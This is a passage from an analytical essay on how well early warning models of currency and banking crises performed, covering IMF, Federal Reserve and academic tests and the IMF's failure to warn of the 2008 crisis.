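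The regression of Sachs and colleagues had explained the aftermath of Mexico's devaluation well, but it explained 1% of the variation in 1997, and its best variant explained 5%. Even when Berg and Pattillo re-estimated the equation with data from the Asian crisis itself, it fitted that crisis slightly worse than the signals approach had forecast it.

Tornell, one of the regression's three authors, published a revised version in 1998 that seemed to forecast the Asian crisis from the Mexican one. The changes looked small, but the regression failed without them, and Tornell made them after the Asian crisis. When two other economists, Bussière and Mulder, tested the revised version on the crises of 1998, it performed poorly.

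Berg and Pattillo answered the question in their title, whether currency crises are predictable, with "yes, but not very well."

### A second test of the signals approach

In *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, Edison (2000) retested the signals approach at the US Federal Reserve. The new version covered 28 countries instead of 20 and added seven indicators, including oil prices, American interest rates and short-term foreign debt relative to reserves. Edison set the thresholds with data up to April 1995 and then followed the composite index through 1999.

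The forecasts for Thailand look better in this version. Six indicators were signalling in May and June 1997, and the index was close to 10 out of a possible 27. But the baht fell at the start of July, so the strongest warning came only weeks before the crisis, too late to be much use. Few indicators signalled in Indonesia at any point before its crisis.

The same timing problem occurred in Mexico, even though Edison used the Mexican crisis of December 1994 to set the thresholds. The real exchange rate signalled in nine of the 24 months before that crisis. Reserves, the ratio of broad money to reserves and the ratio of short-term debt to reserves each signalled once, in the month of the crisis.

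In December 1996 the model's highest probabilities were for Pakistan, South Africa, Brazil and Colombia, followed by Malaysia, the Philippines, Turkey and India. Edison counted this as a fair success because only India avoided serious financial trouble over the next few years. That standard is generous, since the model's own rule allows only 24 months for a warning to prove right, and Brazil gave up its exchange-rate peg in January 1999, 25 months after the warning. The probabilities for Indonesia and South Korea were much lower.

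Edison also found a weakness in how such tests identify crises. This version defines a crisis as a month when the index of exchange-rate and reserve changes exceeds its average by 2.5 standard deviations. A very large crisis raises both the average and the standard deviation, so smaller crises no longer qualify. By this definition, Malaysia had five currency crises in the data up to April 1995 but only one, in 1997, in the data up to 1999. A warning before one of the earlier five would therefore have counted as correct in a test made in 1996 and as a false alarm in a test made in 2000.

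Edison concluded that the model gave many false alarms and missed many crises, but could help economists decide which countries to examine more closely. The index also jumped up and down from month to month, which made it hard to tell a real increase in risk from noise.

### Forecasts made in real time

The tests described so far estimated what a model would have forecast. IMF staff tracked models from 1999, which was a stricter test because nobody can adjust a forecast after the crisis has come. Two of the models, the signals approach and the DCSD model, had 24-month horizons. Berg and colleagues found that one of these did well compared with guesswork and that the evidence on the other was unclear. Two private models with short horizons generally performed poorly.

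Deutsche Bank's Alarm Clock had a poor record at forecasting over a short horizon. The model estimated the chance that a currency would fall by at least 10% in the coming month. It went live in January 2000 and covered 19 emerging economies. Over the next 20 months it issued 48 warnings, but only six such falls occurred, so at least 42 warnings were false. Peter Garber, a strategist at the bank, presented the results at a forum in Washington in November 2001 (transcript in IMF 2016). His account of the error rates was muddled, but the figures he quoted, 67% and 13%, would fit a model that predicted two of the six falls and gave 46 false alarms.

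Garber nevertheless called this a reasonably good performance. The bank had chosen the threshold that would have made the most money in the past, which for a fall of 10% was a probability of only about 2.1%. At such a low threshold, nearly all warnings will be false even if the probabilities are exactly right. An investor, unlike a finance minister, may still profit from a false alarm, because betting against a currency that falls by 6% instead of 10% still makes money. According to Garber, an investor who followed the warnings would have earned about as much as in the historical data.

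The clearest figures on the IMF's models come from GAO, which reported the IMF's internal assessments in 2003. About 80% of the warnings were false alarms, and a crisis occurred in about 9% of the cases without a warning. The models had worked reasonably well before Turkey's crisis in 2001 but had not predicted Argentina's.

The 80% is partly due to the thresholds. The DCSD model issued a warning when the estimated probability of a crisis exceeded 23%, and the signals approach when it exceeded 15%. When a model accurately estimates a 23% chance of a crisis, no crisis follows 77% of the time. An accurate model would still have done somewhat better than the IMF's, because many warnings come from probabilities well above the threshold.

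The 9% is the share of no-crisis forecasts that turned out wrong, not the share of crises that the models missed. The share missed depends on how often the models gave warnings. If they had flagged a quarter of 1,000 cases, they would have given 250 warnings, of which 50 would have been right. About 68 of the 750 cases without a warning would have preceded a crisis, so the models would have missed 57% of the pre-crisis cases. If they had flagged half of all cases, they would have missed 31%. At either rate, a crisis was about twice as likely after a warning as without one.

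### The IMF's economic forecasts

GAO also examined the *World Economic Outlook*, the IMF's twice-yearly economic forecasts. Until 1999 it was the IMF's main tool for identifying countries at risk, and it remained part of the quarterly assessment of emerging economies, though it is not an early warning system. A severe financial crisis usually brings a recession, so a forecaster who can predict recessions should have some chance of predicting crises too.

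Between 1991 and 2001 there were 134 recessions in 87 emerging economies. The *World Economic Outlook* forecast 15 of them, or 11%. In nearly all the other cases it forecast growth. It was much more likely to forecast a recession if the country was already in one. That helps little with financial crises, because almost all the crisis recessions of the decade followed a year of growth.

In the 14 major crises that GAO examined separately, forecasts for the first full year of the crisis averaged 4.4% growth, but the average result was a 5.7% contraction.

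Forecasts of the current account, which the IMF considered a key variable for anticipating crises, were also poor. For more than three-quarters of the 87 countries, it would have been more accurate to assume that next year's balance would equal this year's. The same was true of six of the seven rich economies in the G7, so bad data from poor countries cannot be the whole explanation.

The IMF objected that GAO had overstated the importance of the forecasts and models, which staff used alongside other evidence. GAO answered that it had examined all six parts of the assessment, but that only these two were mature and could be measured. The IMF had not released performance data on the other four, which it treated as internal deliberations. The IMF's country specialists may have corrected the models' mistakes, but outsiders could not check.

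### More indicators and a different method

The models may have used too few indicators and combined them too simply. In *Can We Predict the Next Capital Account Crisis?*, Chamon, Manasse and Prati (2007) tried more than 100 indicators in a binary tree to predict capital account crises, which are sudden, large reversals in the flow of private foreign money into a country. Their data covered 49 countries from 1994 to 2005 and included 34 crises.

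The tree produces simple rules. In one group of countries, for example, reserves covered less than 80% of short-term foreign debt plus the current account deficit, and foreign debt exceeded 24% of GDP and was not falling quickly. A crisis followed within a year in 21% of these cases, compared with 6% in the whole sample. The economists considered a missed crisis much worse than a false alarm, so they classified a group as crisis-prone if crises were at least twice as common there as in the whole sample.

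The tree identified 30 of the 34 crises (88%) in the data used to build it, while the older models typically identified 60 to 70%. The economists then rebuilt it for each of three years, using only earlier data.

| Year | Crises | Predicted | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 5 | 3, including Argentina and Turkey | 2 |
| 2002 | 4 | 0 | Brazil, Colombia, Israel, Uruguay |
| 2003 | 2 | Dominican Republic, Jamaica | 0 |

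The trees therefore caught five of 11 crises (45%) out of sample, compared with 88% in sample. Eleven crises are too few to show whether trees forecast better than older methods, but a drop this large suggests that much of the in-sample success came from fitting chance patterns in the data.

The data began too late for a normal test on the Asian crisis, so Chamon and colleagues built a tree without the East Asian countries and applied it to them. At the first split, low reserves put Thailand, Indonesia, South Korea and the Philippines in a group with twice the usual risk. Further splits then moved all four to the safe groups because their currencies did not look overvalued and their public finances were sound, which are good signs of safety in most countries but were not in Asia.

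World conditions also mattered. In countries with low reserves, the frequency of crises was 22.6% when the prices of their export commodities were at least 13.5% below the historical average, and 2.8% when prices were higher. This helps explain past crises, but a forecaster would have to predict commodity prices before using it to predict new ones.

### The United States and Britain before the 2008 crisis

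All of these tests concerned currencies or foreign capital, mostly in emerging economies. Davis and Karim asked whether models of banking crises could have given warning of the subprime crisis. They built a logit model and a binary tree using data on 105 countries from 1979 to 1999, then applied both to the United States and Britain from 2000 to 2007. They dated the start of the crisis to 2007 in both countries. The table gives the estimated chance of a banking crisis in each year.

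| Year | United States, logit | United States, tree | Britain, logit | Britain, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1.46% | 0.60% | 5.04% | 0.60% |
| 2001 | 1.92% | 0.60% | 6.41% | 0.60% |
| 2002 | 1.48% | 0.60% | 6.88% | 0.60% |
| 2003 | 1.42% | 0.60% | 7.57% | 0.60% |
| 2004 | 1.08% | 0.60% | 5.37% | 0.60% |
| 2005 | 1.24% | 0.60% | 5.91% | 0.60% |
| 2006 | 1.28% | 0.60% | 3.23% | 0.60% |
| 2007 | 0.99% | 0.60% | 3.35% | 0.60% |

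For the United States, the logit's estimated probability of a crisis was lowest in the year the crisis began. It was highest for 2001, after technology shares fell, but no banking crisis followed. For Britain, the estimate rose until 2003 and then more than halved. The tree put both countries in the same low-risk group every year, so its estimate never changed. Davis and Karim also looked at Australia, Canada, Denmark, Japan and Iceland. In most of the countries they examined, the probabilities did not rise much in the two years before the crisis.

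The logit failed even though it used better information than anyone had at the time. Nearly all its variables describe the same year as the crisis, so its estimates are not strictly forecasts. The estimate for 2007, for example, uses economic growth in 2007, which a forecaster at the end of 2006 would have had to guess.

If the user takes all of these low probabilities to mean "no crisis", each model was right about the United States in seven years out of eight, or 87.5% of the time. Davis and Karim report this figure and point out that the models were right in every calm year and wrong in the crisis year. A forecast of "no crisis" every year, made without looking at any data, would have had the same score.

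The logit failed because it gave weight to the wrong variables and could barely detect a lending boom. Only economic growth, the terms of trade, income per person and the ratio of broad money to reserves had statistically significant effects. Credit growth and the ratio of private credit to GDP had no significant effect, and an increase of 50 percentage points in the credit ratio would have lowered the estimated odds of a crisis by about 3%.

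In the model, each percentage point of slower economic growth raised the odds of a crisis by about 10%, which was far too little to matter here. Crises made up 68 of the 1,039 observations used to build the model, or about 6.5%. With everything else unchanged, American growth in 2007 would have had to be about 20 percentage points lower for the estimated risk to reach even that average.

The tree did use credit growth, as its first split, but in the opposite direction from the theory of lending booms. Crises were more than twice as common where real credit had shrunk by over 4% as in all other cases. A country where credit was growing went to the safer side, however fast the growth. It could still end up in a risky group if, for example, its real interest rate was above 14% or its currency had lost more than 39% of its value, but neither was true of the United States or Britain. Falling credit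 may also result from banking trouble that has already started, since failing banks stop lending. In that case, the first split was based on a symptom of crises rather than an early sign.

Most of the crises in the data were very different from the one in 2007. Of the 72 banking crises between 1979 and 2003, 65 were in emerging economies. In many of those countries a crisis came with a recession, a fall in export prices or a collapsing currency, and the models used these as warning signs. The other seven were in Finland, Italy, Japan, Norway, Portugal, Sweden and the United States. The US crisis is dated from 1980 to 1992. The tree did give the United States a higher probability, about 8%, for most years between 1986 and 1992, when many American savings banks failed. The logit showed no such rise, even though those years were in the data used to build it.

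Davis and Karim's results show only that these two models could not predict the subprime crisis from these 12 variables. The two economists concluded more broadly that national economic statistics contained no warning of it, but none of the variables measured house prices, mortgage quality or the debts of the investment vehicles that banks kept off their balance sheets. They proposed a separate model for rich countries that would include data on banks, such as the cost of insuring against a bank's default. They also noted that a model of crises in single countries is poorly suited to predicting a crisis that spreads across the world.

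Davis and Karim had more confidence in a checklist that Davis had developed from 1995 onward. It includes easy monetary policy or deregulation, new competitors in financial markets, rising debt and asset prices, financial innovation, and banks with concentrated risks or thin capital. Most of these were present in 2007. Most were also present in 2005 and 2006, which Davis and Karim saw as a weakness, but many other models count a warning as correct if a crisis follows within two years, so a warning in either year would have counted. The larger problem is that the checklist has no thresholds. Davis and Karim applied it when they already knew what had happened, and they acknowledge that many of the same features occur in normal times.

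### Countries outside the models

The IMF's early warning models, and the quarterly assessment that used them, covered only emerging economies, so the IMF could not have received any warning about the United States from them. Deutsche Bank's model excluded industrial countries, and the decision trees built by Chamon and colleagues covered mainly emerging economies with access to foreign capital.

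Edison's 28 countries included some rich ones, such as Sweden and Spain, but not the United States or Britain. The United States is hard to include in such a model because Edison measured most currencies against the dollar, and the rest against the German mark. Even if it had been included, a US banking crisis would have counted only if it led to an attack on the dollar.

This was a reasonable choice after the crises of the 1990s, but it meant that the IMF's systematic search for vulnerable countries left out the place where the largest crisis in decades was developing. The failure to foresee the 2008 crisis was therefore partly due to limited coverage rather than poor forecasting.

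Davis and Karim's models covered the United States and Britain but gave no warning for either, so wider coverage alone would not have been enough. A model built only for rich countries would have had to be fitted to the seven rich-country crises in the data, fewer than the number of variables. Before 2002, other economists had already taken a different approach by testing the credit gap described earlier on both rich and emerging countries.

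### Compared with what?

The usual defence of the models is that nothing else worked better. The alternatives were credit ratings, market prices and the opinions of analysts.

For currency crises, the evidence supports this defence. Berg and Pattillo cite Goldfajn and Valdés's finding that currency traders' expectations did not help to predict crises. They also tested another market measure, the gap between a country's interest rate and foreign rates. It was somewhat related to crises in past data, but it fitted much worse than the signals approach and did not help out of sample. Professional forecasters were not a better alternative either. GAO reviewed studies of economic forecasts and found that private forecasters also failed to foresee recessions and were about as accurate as the IMF.

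In 1999 Berg and Pattillo concluded only that the signals approach beat guesswork, and warned that it might not beat an informed observer. The later study by Berg and colleagues made part of that comparison. The more successful of the two long-horizon models did well against agency ratings and analysts' scores of currency risk. This is the best evidence in the models' favour, because the forecasts were made in advance and compared with what an official or investor could have used instead. However, it covers only a few years, and the other long-horizon model gave no clear result.

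Davis and Karim also defend the models on the ground that bank rescues cost more than false alarms. That argument can justify a model that warns too often, but not one that gives no warning. For the United States in 2007, the logit was worse than having no model at all, because it estimated the probability of a crisis at 0.99%, when about 6.5% of the observations in the data were crises.

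## Why did the IMF not warn of the 2008 crisis?

The IMF's economists covered the United States even though its statistical models left the country out. They hold regular consultations with each member country about its economy and policies. Besides the *World Economic Outlook*, they publish the *Global Financial Stability Report*, which covers banks and financial markets. One of the main purposes of this work, which the IMF calls surveillance, is to warn members of danger.

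The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which is independent of IMF management, investigated why surveillance produced no clear warning before the crisis. *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (Lamdany and Wagner, 2011) examined whether staff had identified the weaknesses that led to the crisis and told member countries about them. The evaluators did not blame the IMF for failing to predict the crisis or its date.

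### Good news in the headlines

IMF staff noticed many of the weaknesses and described them in the *Global Financial Stability Report*, but the IMF's headline messages were much more optimistic.

| Period | Headline message | Risks listed in the *Global Financial Stability Report* |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–05 | World outlook "among the rosiest" in a decade | Asset bubbles; complacent investors; complex instruments that might be hard to sell in a panic |
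| 2006 | World economy in an "extraordinary purple patch" | Trouble spreading from rich countries to others |
| April 2007 | Strong growth will continue; risks have declined since September | Investors crowded into the same positions; subprime losses spreading to other mortgage securities |

Staff listed these risks in general terms, without estimating how likely or costly they were. Officials in member countries later complained of a "laundry list", and many admitted reading only the executive summaries. Like Davis's checklist, these lists had no threshold, so a reader couldn't tell whether one year was more dangerous than the last.

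When IMF staff assessed a risk, they sometimes dismissed it too easily. In April 2006, shortly before American house prices peaked, they considered the growing share of unusual mortgages, such as loans that initially require only interest payments. They expected little harm to the financial sector because few people had defaulted on home loans in the past and securitisation spread the losses. But the past defaults were mostly on ordinary mortgages, and the new kinds had almost no track record.

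Most IMF staff seem to have believed the IMF's optimistic public statements, rather than knowing more and keeping quiet to avoid a panic. They were just as optimistic in confidential sessions of the Executive Board, whose members represent the IMF's member countries, and in July 2007 they raised their growth forecast there. However, officials told Lamdany and Wagner that the IMF has to be careful not to cause the crisis it warns about, and that staff sometimes delivered sensitive messages orally. Some of the recipients could not remember what the message was.

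In spring 2005, one IMF Executive Director said that the staff were describing the calm before a storm, and several others objected to the upbeat tone of the staff's reports. The reports became more cautious in October 2007, after the turmoil had begun, but staff still expected large banks to cope. In April 2008, they estimated that financial losses could reach $1 trillion, which senior officials in some rich countries called alarmist. That summer, shortly before Lehman Brothers failed, the IMF's management said that the worst news was over.

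### The danger that the IMF did watch

The IMF warned clearly and often of one risk, that foreign investors would suddenly sell their dollar assets, causing the dollar to collapse and interest rates to jump. The United States had a large current account deficit, which it financed by borrowing from abroad, while Asian countries and oil exporters had large surpluses. In 2006 and 2007 the IMF held special talks on these imbalances with the United States, China, the euro area, Japan and Saudi Arabia.

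During the crisis, investors bought dollars because they considered them safe, and interest rates around the world fell to new lows. But the IMF had reason to worry about the deficit. Many economists believe that foreign money helped keep American interest rates low, which pushed up asset prices and encouraged investors to take more risk in search of higher returns. The IMF's mistake was to look for the danger in the currency market rather than in the banks and mortgage securities that the money was flowing into.

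Some IMF staff came close to seeing the danger. In 2006 one department showed that the US current account closely followed the balance between households' saving and investment, and had little connection with the government's budget. This pointed to household borrowing, but the IMF's main recommendation was still a smaller budget deficit.

In the same year, IMF financial experts wrote a background paper for the special talks. They explained that banks in several countries were heavily exposed to American mortgages and that it was unclear which institutions would bear the losses if borrowers defaulted, so trouble could spread from one institution to another. Nobody followed up on the paper, and a proposal for a second round of talks, about the financial sector, failed because too few of the countries concerned supported it.

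### The United States, Britain and the countries told to copy them

In its consultations with the United States, the IMF mostly agreed with the Federal Reserve. In 2006 its staff attributed the spread of exotic mortgages to lenders' better data and financial tools. They first analysed subprime lending in July 2007, more than six months after problems had appeared, and still thought a soft landing was the most likely outcome.

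The American authorities also refused a Financial Sector Assessment, a detailed examination of a country's banks and regulation, although the IMF asked repeatedly between 2004 and 2007. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office regretted the refusal but doubted that an assessment would have made much difference. Britain's experience supports that doubt. In 2006 the examiners there noted weaker loans, more subprime lending and banks' growing reliance on borrowing from financial markets instead of depositors. They still concluded that the British banking system was among the strongest in the rich world. The next year the Bank of England lent emergency funds to Northern Rock, a mortgage bank that relied heavily on market borrowing.

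Iceland was an even clearer case. Its banks' assets had grown from about 100% of GDP in 2003 to almost 1,000%. In 2007 IMF staff noted the banks' size but worried more about an overheating economy, and called the country's medium-term prospects "enviable". One member of the Executive Board compared Iceland to a hedge fund that borrows abroad to buy foreign assets. After the 2007 consultation, the IMF's Iceland team had no leader for about six months.

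The IMF also encouraged other rich countries to become more like the United States and Britain. Staff told Germany in 2006 that its banks were not profitable or innovative enough, and observed in 2007 that Canada's cautious banks earned much lower returns than American ones. Some of the rules and habits the IMF wanted to change later helped protect these countries. High profits can come from risks that have not yet gone wrong. A senior IMF official later told the evaluators that American and British bank profits had been one of the main warning signs the IMF missed.

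Wagner (2010), in a background paper also titled *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis*, found that the IMF clearly warned emerging economies about credit booms, overheating and unsustainable debt, but typically did not warn rich countries with similar problems. In the Vulnerability Exercise, an assessment of emerging economies that the IMF began in 2001, staff used data up to September 2007 and rated every emerging economy that later asked for an IMF loan programme as having medium or high vulnerability. This is limited evidence that the exercise could predict crises, because a system that rates most countries medium or high will catch nearly every crisis.

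In 2003 and 2004, some senior staff and Executive Directors proposed including rich countries in this exercise, but the IMF decided against it. The evaluators could not fully establish why, but some senior staff said that it would have been uncomfortable to tell those governments that they were on the list.

### Rajan's warning

The best-known warning from inside the IMF came from its chief economist, Raghuram Rajan, at a Federal Reserve conference in Jackson Hole in August 2005. He argued that financial innovation could make a severe crisis more likely, although it also spread risk among more investors, which most economists thought had made the system safer.

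Rajan argued that the way investment managers were paid gave them growing incentives to take risks, especially when low interest rates made safe returns hard to find, and that this could drive asset prices far above what was justified. Institutions other than banks also held more of people's savings, and the market for credit default swaps, contracts that insure against a borrower's default, was growing exponentially. If investors lost confidence, banks might stop lending to one another and a full-blown liquidity crisis could follow. Rajan wanted closer supervision and asked central banks to watch for shortages of liquidity.

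Two years later, banks did become reluctant to lend to one another. Rajan had not predicted when this would happen or that subprime mortgages would start it. He had called a severe downturn unlikely but very costly. Still, he had described how a crisis could spread, which most of the IMF's lists of risks did not.

The IMF put the speech on its website, and Rajan repeated the argument elsewhere, but it had no effect on the IMF's work programme or main reports. Staff most often told the evaluators that colleagues thought the danger improbable because they considered financial markets inherently stable. Others said that some departments objected to Rajan taking the lead on financial issues. The evaluators concluded that responsibility for following up was unclear. More junior staff had little reason to press the IMF to investigate a risk when even its chief economist could not get it to do so.

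### Why the warnings had so little effect

Lamdany and Wagner considered the staff's beliefs the most important cause. Most staff were macroeconomists with similar training, who thought market discipline would prevent serious problems at banks and that rich countries were unlikely to have a financial crisis. The evaluators called this groupthink, the tendency of a close-knit group not to question its basic assumptions. They also thought staff paid attention to evidence about the dollar because the staff already expected problems with it.

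IMF staff replied that "groupthink" describes the failure as much as it explains it. They also doubted that hiring more financial experts would have helped, since most financial experts had missed the crisis too, and the people the evaluators praised for foresight were mainly macroeconomists with doctorates from American or British universities. The second point is a good objection to the proposed remedy, but staff did not deny that their colleagues had shared the wrong assumptions.

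Those assumptions were also built into the IMF's methods. The models that staff respected most represented money and asset markets only crudely, so a banking crisis could hardly occur in them. Olivier Blanchard, a later IMF chief economist, admitted in 2009 that until recently he had thought finance mattered relatively little for economic fluctuations. Stress tests, which estimate how banks would fare in a bad scenario, usually left out cash shortages and the losses that failing banks cause one another. Staff seldom examined the balance sheets of households and banks, and when they did, they sometimes valued assets at bubble prices, which made borrowers look richer than they were.

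The IMF's departments also shared little information. In one survey, almost half of respondents in the departments that deal with individual countries said they seldom or never used the *Global Financial Stability Report*. The most common reason they gave was that it contained little about their countries. Departments commented on one another's drafts, but so late that the writers could rarely make major changes.

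Many staff deferred to the authorities of large countries, who had more data on their banks and employed many highly qualified economists. Some were afraid to disagree. They told the evaluators that the largest members in effect owned the IMF, and that management would side with a government in a dispute. Staff reported no open pressure from the United States, but officials in some other large rich countries pressed them to soften criticism. One staff member described the final meetings as negotiations over wording.

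Staff also had career reasons to conform. Several senior staff said that strong dissent could ruin a career, while nobody suffered for a conventional assessment that turned out to be wrong. When one of the departments whose countries were hit hardest surveyed its staff in October 2009, just under half of its economists agreed that others listened to their ideas.

Much of this evidence comes from interviews and surveys after the crisis, when staff had reason to blame the institution instead of their own judgement. The evaluators also acknowledged that their ranking of the causes was subjective. But several earlier reviews had found the same problems. A 1995 review, conducted after the Mexican crisis, found that the IMF's culture discouraged frank discussion of risks. A 2005 review criticised the separation between departments and recommended putting financial issues at the centre of the IMF's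 work.

Comparisons between countries suggest that deference and the belief that large rich countries were safe mattered more than weak methods. The IMF had the same divided departments and favoured the same models when it gave blunt warnings to emerging economies, so neither can fully explain its silence about the United States. The same unit covered Ireland and Britain, yet staff warned Ireland about its banks' exposure to property and did not give Britain the same warning. In Switzerland, where the authorities appreciated frank advice, staff openly raised concerns about the high leverage of the two largest banks.

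The evaluators and the staff disagreed most about data. Staff said that they could not see what banks held off their balance sheets or how institutions were connected, and that supervisors refused to share important figures. The evaluators replied that staff had ignored or misread available data on credit growth and leverage, and had produced their April 2008 estimate of huge losses without any additional access to data. Missing data can explain why staff did not know how large the problem was, but not why they praised securitisation for spreading risk, because they also lacked the data to know whether it did.

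### Did the reforms work?

Dominique Strauss-Kahn, then the IMF's managing director, called the failure humbling and broadly endorsed the recommendations. By 2011 the IMF had already added rich countries to its Vulnerability Exercise and made financial assessments compulsory for the most important financial centres, so the United States could no longer refuse one.

Staff resisted one proposal, that the IMF should more often err on the side of emphasising risks. They feared it would lead to more false alarms and routine lists of risks, which would make members less attentive. The objection has some force, because the reports before 2007 listed plenty of risks but did not judge which mattered most.

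Later reviews found progress, but also some of the same problems. In 2014 the IMF Independent Evaluation Office reported that its first 20 evaluations had repeatedly found departments working separately, poor attention to risk and uneven treatment of members. *Independent evaluations continue to lack traction at IMF* (Bretton Woods Project, 2018) reports that a later outside review found too many of the office's recommendations stayed open for too long.

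*IMF Financial Surveillance* (Lamdany, Takagi and colleagues, 2019), the fullest later assessment, found that surveillance of the financial sector had improved substantially. However, country teams still often lacked financial expertise, and the budget for financial surveillance was only around its mid-2000s level. No major crisis had yet tested the reforms.

In their 2026 consultation with the United States, IMF staff called the country's public finances a growing risk to global stability. But Mühleisen (2026), a former IMF official, observed in *The IMF's policy advice needs a louder voice* that this finding did not appear in the *World Economic Outlook* or in the managing director's speech before the IMF's spring meetings. The finding was public this time, but as before 2007, it was missing from the messages that most people hear. Mühleisen also considered the pressure on staff to soften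 their reviews of large economies an unsolved problem.

### What other institutions expected in spring 2007

The IMF was not the only institution to publish a reassuring report just before the crisis. Davis and Karim compared the main messages of four reports from April and June 2007.

| Institution | Overall view | Main dangers described |
|---|---|---|
| IMF | Strong foundations; subprime losses may be contained | Subprime losses spreading to other mortgage securities; company debt from buyouts |
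| Bank of England | British financial system "highly resilient" | Banks stuck with loans they cannot securitise; markets in which it becomes hard to sell |
| European Central Bank (ECB) | Continued stability most likely | European institutions' exposure to subprime loans; a sudden loss of liquidity |
| BIS | Many measures far from normal; a rare shock could cost more than people think | Careless lending; overpriced assets; losses for banks and hedge funds |

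The Bank of England described an important part of the crisis but expected it in a different market. It treated subprime mortgages as an example of what might happen if a larger market, such as lending to companies, ran into trouble. The ECB drew a useful conclusion from the minor turmoil earlier that year. Markets had recovered while money was plentiful and financial firms were in good shape, it said in a press release, so the episode was weak evidence of how they would handle a larger shock. IMF staff had told their Executive Board in March that the same turmoil did not justify a fundamental reassessment.

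The BIS came closest to warning of the crisis. It criticised the practice of making loans in order to sell them, because lenders who don't keep a loan have less reason to check the borrower. It also discussed what governments should do if a crisis came, including closing failing banks. But according to a summary in Skeptical Speculator's *BIS annual report* (2007), the first concern in its report's conclusion was inflation, and another was a disruptive change in exchange rates, which also worried the IMF. An AFP story in The Financial Express, *BIS urges tightening of monetary policy* (2007), began by reporting that the world economy was in good health.

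None of the four institutions emphasized the investment vehicles that banks kept off their balance sheets, and none foresaw the collapse of lending between banks or the scale of the crisis. Davis and Karim add that none considered how financial trouble might damage the wider economy. This seems too harsh on the BIS, which had warned that bad debts could hold back growth for years, as they had in Japan.

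### Did nobody see it coming?

The evaluators' list of early warnings shows that some people foresaw important parts of the crisis, although many officials said afterwards that nobody could have. In 1998 the US regulator of derivatives, contracts whose value depends on other assets, called for closer oversight of those traded privately. In 2005 the economist Robert Shiller warned about house prices, and the investor Michael Burry recognised that a bubble built on subprime mortgages could not last. In September 2006 the economist Nouriel Roubini spoke at the IMF, and in his work that year he asked who held the mortgage risk and what would happen to them when house prices fell. By then, American newspapers were reporting the danger of a housing bust on their front pages.

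A sceptic can reply that some forecasters will be right by chance. If 1,000 economists comment in public and 3% of them predict a crisis every year, whatever the evidence, about 30 will have predicted any crisis that comes. The evaluators chose their examples after the crisis and did not count similar warnings that came to nothing, so their list cannot show that these people were better forecasters than others.

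Third World Network reported in 2008 that the BIS had warned repeatedly over the previous decade about credit and low interest rates. Under the 24-month rule that many early warning models use, most of those warnings would count as false alarms. John Q (2008) observed in *The unsustainable has run its course* that the BIS is usually more pessimistic than national central banks because it has less need to worry about public confidence or political criticism. A pessimistic report from the BIS is therefore weaker evidence of danger than the same report from a usually optimistic central bank.

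IMF staff defended themselves with a similar argument, saying they had probably considered the dissenting views but found more evidence on the other side. This is a reasonable defence of choosing one forecast over another, but some of the warnings raised questions that the IMF could have investigated without deciding which forecast was right. The most important was who would lose money if American mortgages failed. The IMF's own experts had written in 2006 that the answer was largely unknown. Supervisors might still have withheld the data, but the IMF could at least have told its members how little was known. Instead, its 2007 report on the United States cited the "wide dispersion of risk" as a reason why subprime losses had not spread further.

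## Could the known indicators have shown which countries would be hit?

The data could have contained a warning even though the IMF gave none. Economists had published dozens of leading indicators by 2007. After the crash, several economists checked which of these would have identified the countries that were hit, and they reached different answers. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco published two short articles on this in September 2009. *Predicting Crises, Part I* (Trehan, 2009) found that two indicators that other economists had proposed in 2002 would both have signalled trouble in the United States. *Predicting Crises, Part II* (Rose and Spiegel, 2009) concluded that early warning models would not have predicted how badly different countries would suffer.

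These findings are compatible, because a crisis can start in one country and do its worst damage in another. But some economists who asked the same question as Rose and Spiegel got a different answer, including Jeffrey Frankel, who had built the 1996 probit model of currency crashes with Rose.

### Sixty possible causes

In *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, Rose and Spiegel (2009) compared 107 countries, including all those with an income per person of at least $10,000 in 2003. They measured the damage by each country's economic growth in 2008 and that year's changes in its share prices, exchange rate and credit rating. They looked for causes among more than sixty variables from 2006 or earlier, covering bank regulation, credit, house and share prices, foreign debt, reserves, budgets, political institutions and geography.

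No single figure shows how severe a country's crisis was, so they treated severity as a hidden quantity that affects all four. Their model has two parts:

symptom = β × severity + error

severity = γ × cause + error

Each of the four symptoms has its own β. Rose and Spiegel estimated both parts together, so the severity score reflects what the symptoms have in common, and γ shows whether a possible cause was associated with a worse crisis. They tested the possible causes one at a time, controlling for population and income each time. This was easier than forecasting because they already knew that a crisis had happened and when.

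Countries whose share markets had grown fastest relative to GDP between 2003 and 2006 suffered more in 2008, and this was the only cause that held up in every version of the test. The estimate was about five times its standard error (a measure of how far chance alone might move it), and economists usually want at least two. The estimate for the rise in property prices over the same years was only about half its standard error. An index of how strictly countries regulated bank capital showed no relation to the damage either.

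A few other variables mattered in some versions. Countries with current account deficits seemed to suffer more, but the effect disappeared when Rose and Spiegel grouped countries by region and income level. The estimate for short-term debt relative to reserves changed sign when they left out the exchange rate. With more than sixty variables tested at the usual 5% level, about three would look significant by chance, so these scattered results are weak evidence.

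Even the share-market result is less useful than it looks. One of the four symptoms was the fall in share prices, and the markets that had risen the most had the furthest to fall. The variable may therefore have partly predicted the end of a share boom rather than damage to the wider economy.

Rose and Spiegel considered three explanations for finding so little. Each country's crisis might have had its own causes, but then it would be odd for so many to start at once. A global shock might have hit every country, or the crisis might have spread from the United States. If either happened, the variables they tested did not show which countries could withstand it. Most of these variables describe a country on its own and would not show, for example, how many American mortgage securities its banks held.

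### Different measures of damage

Bussière (2013), in *In Defense of Early Warning Signals*, objected that Rose and Spiegel's severity score mixes events with different causes. A recession, a share-market crash and a run on a currency need not have the same warning signs. Bussière therefore looked only at pressure on currencies, measured by depreciation and loss of reserves from September to December 2008, and used a model that he and Mulder had published in 1999:

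pressure = −20.78 − 0.38*D* + 0.28*S* + 1.67*C*

Here *D* is the currency's real depreciation over the previous four years, in percent, which is negative if the currency has risen. *S* is short-term foreign debt as a percentage of reserves, and *C* is the current account deficit as a percentage of GDP. In 2008 Turkey's current account deficit was 8.2% of GDP, which added 13.7 to its forecast, and its short-term foreign debt was 89% of reserves, which added 24.9. The constant and the exchange rate term together lowered the forecast to 27.4, compared with an actual figure of 19.5.

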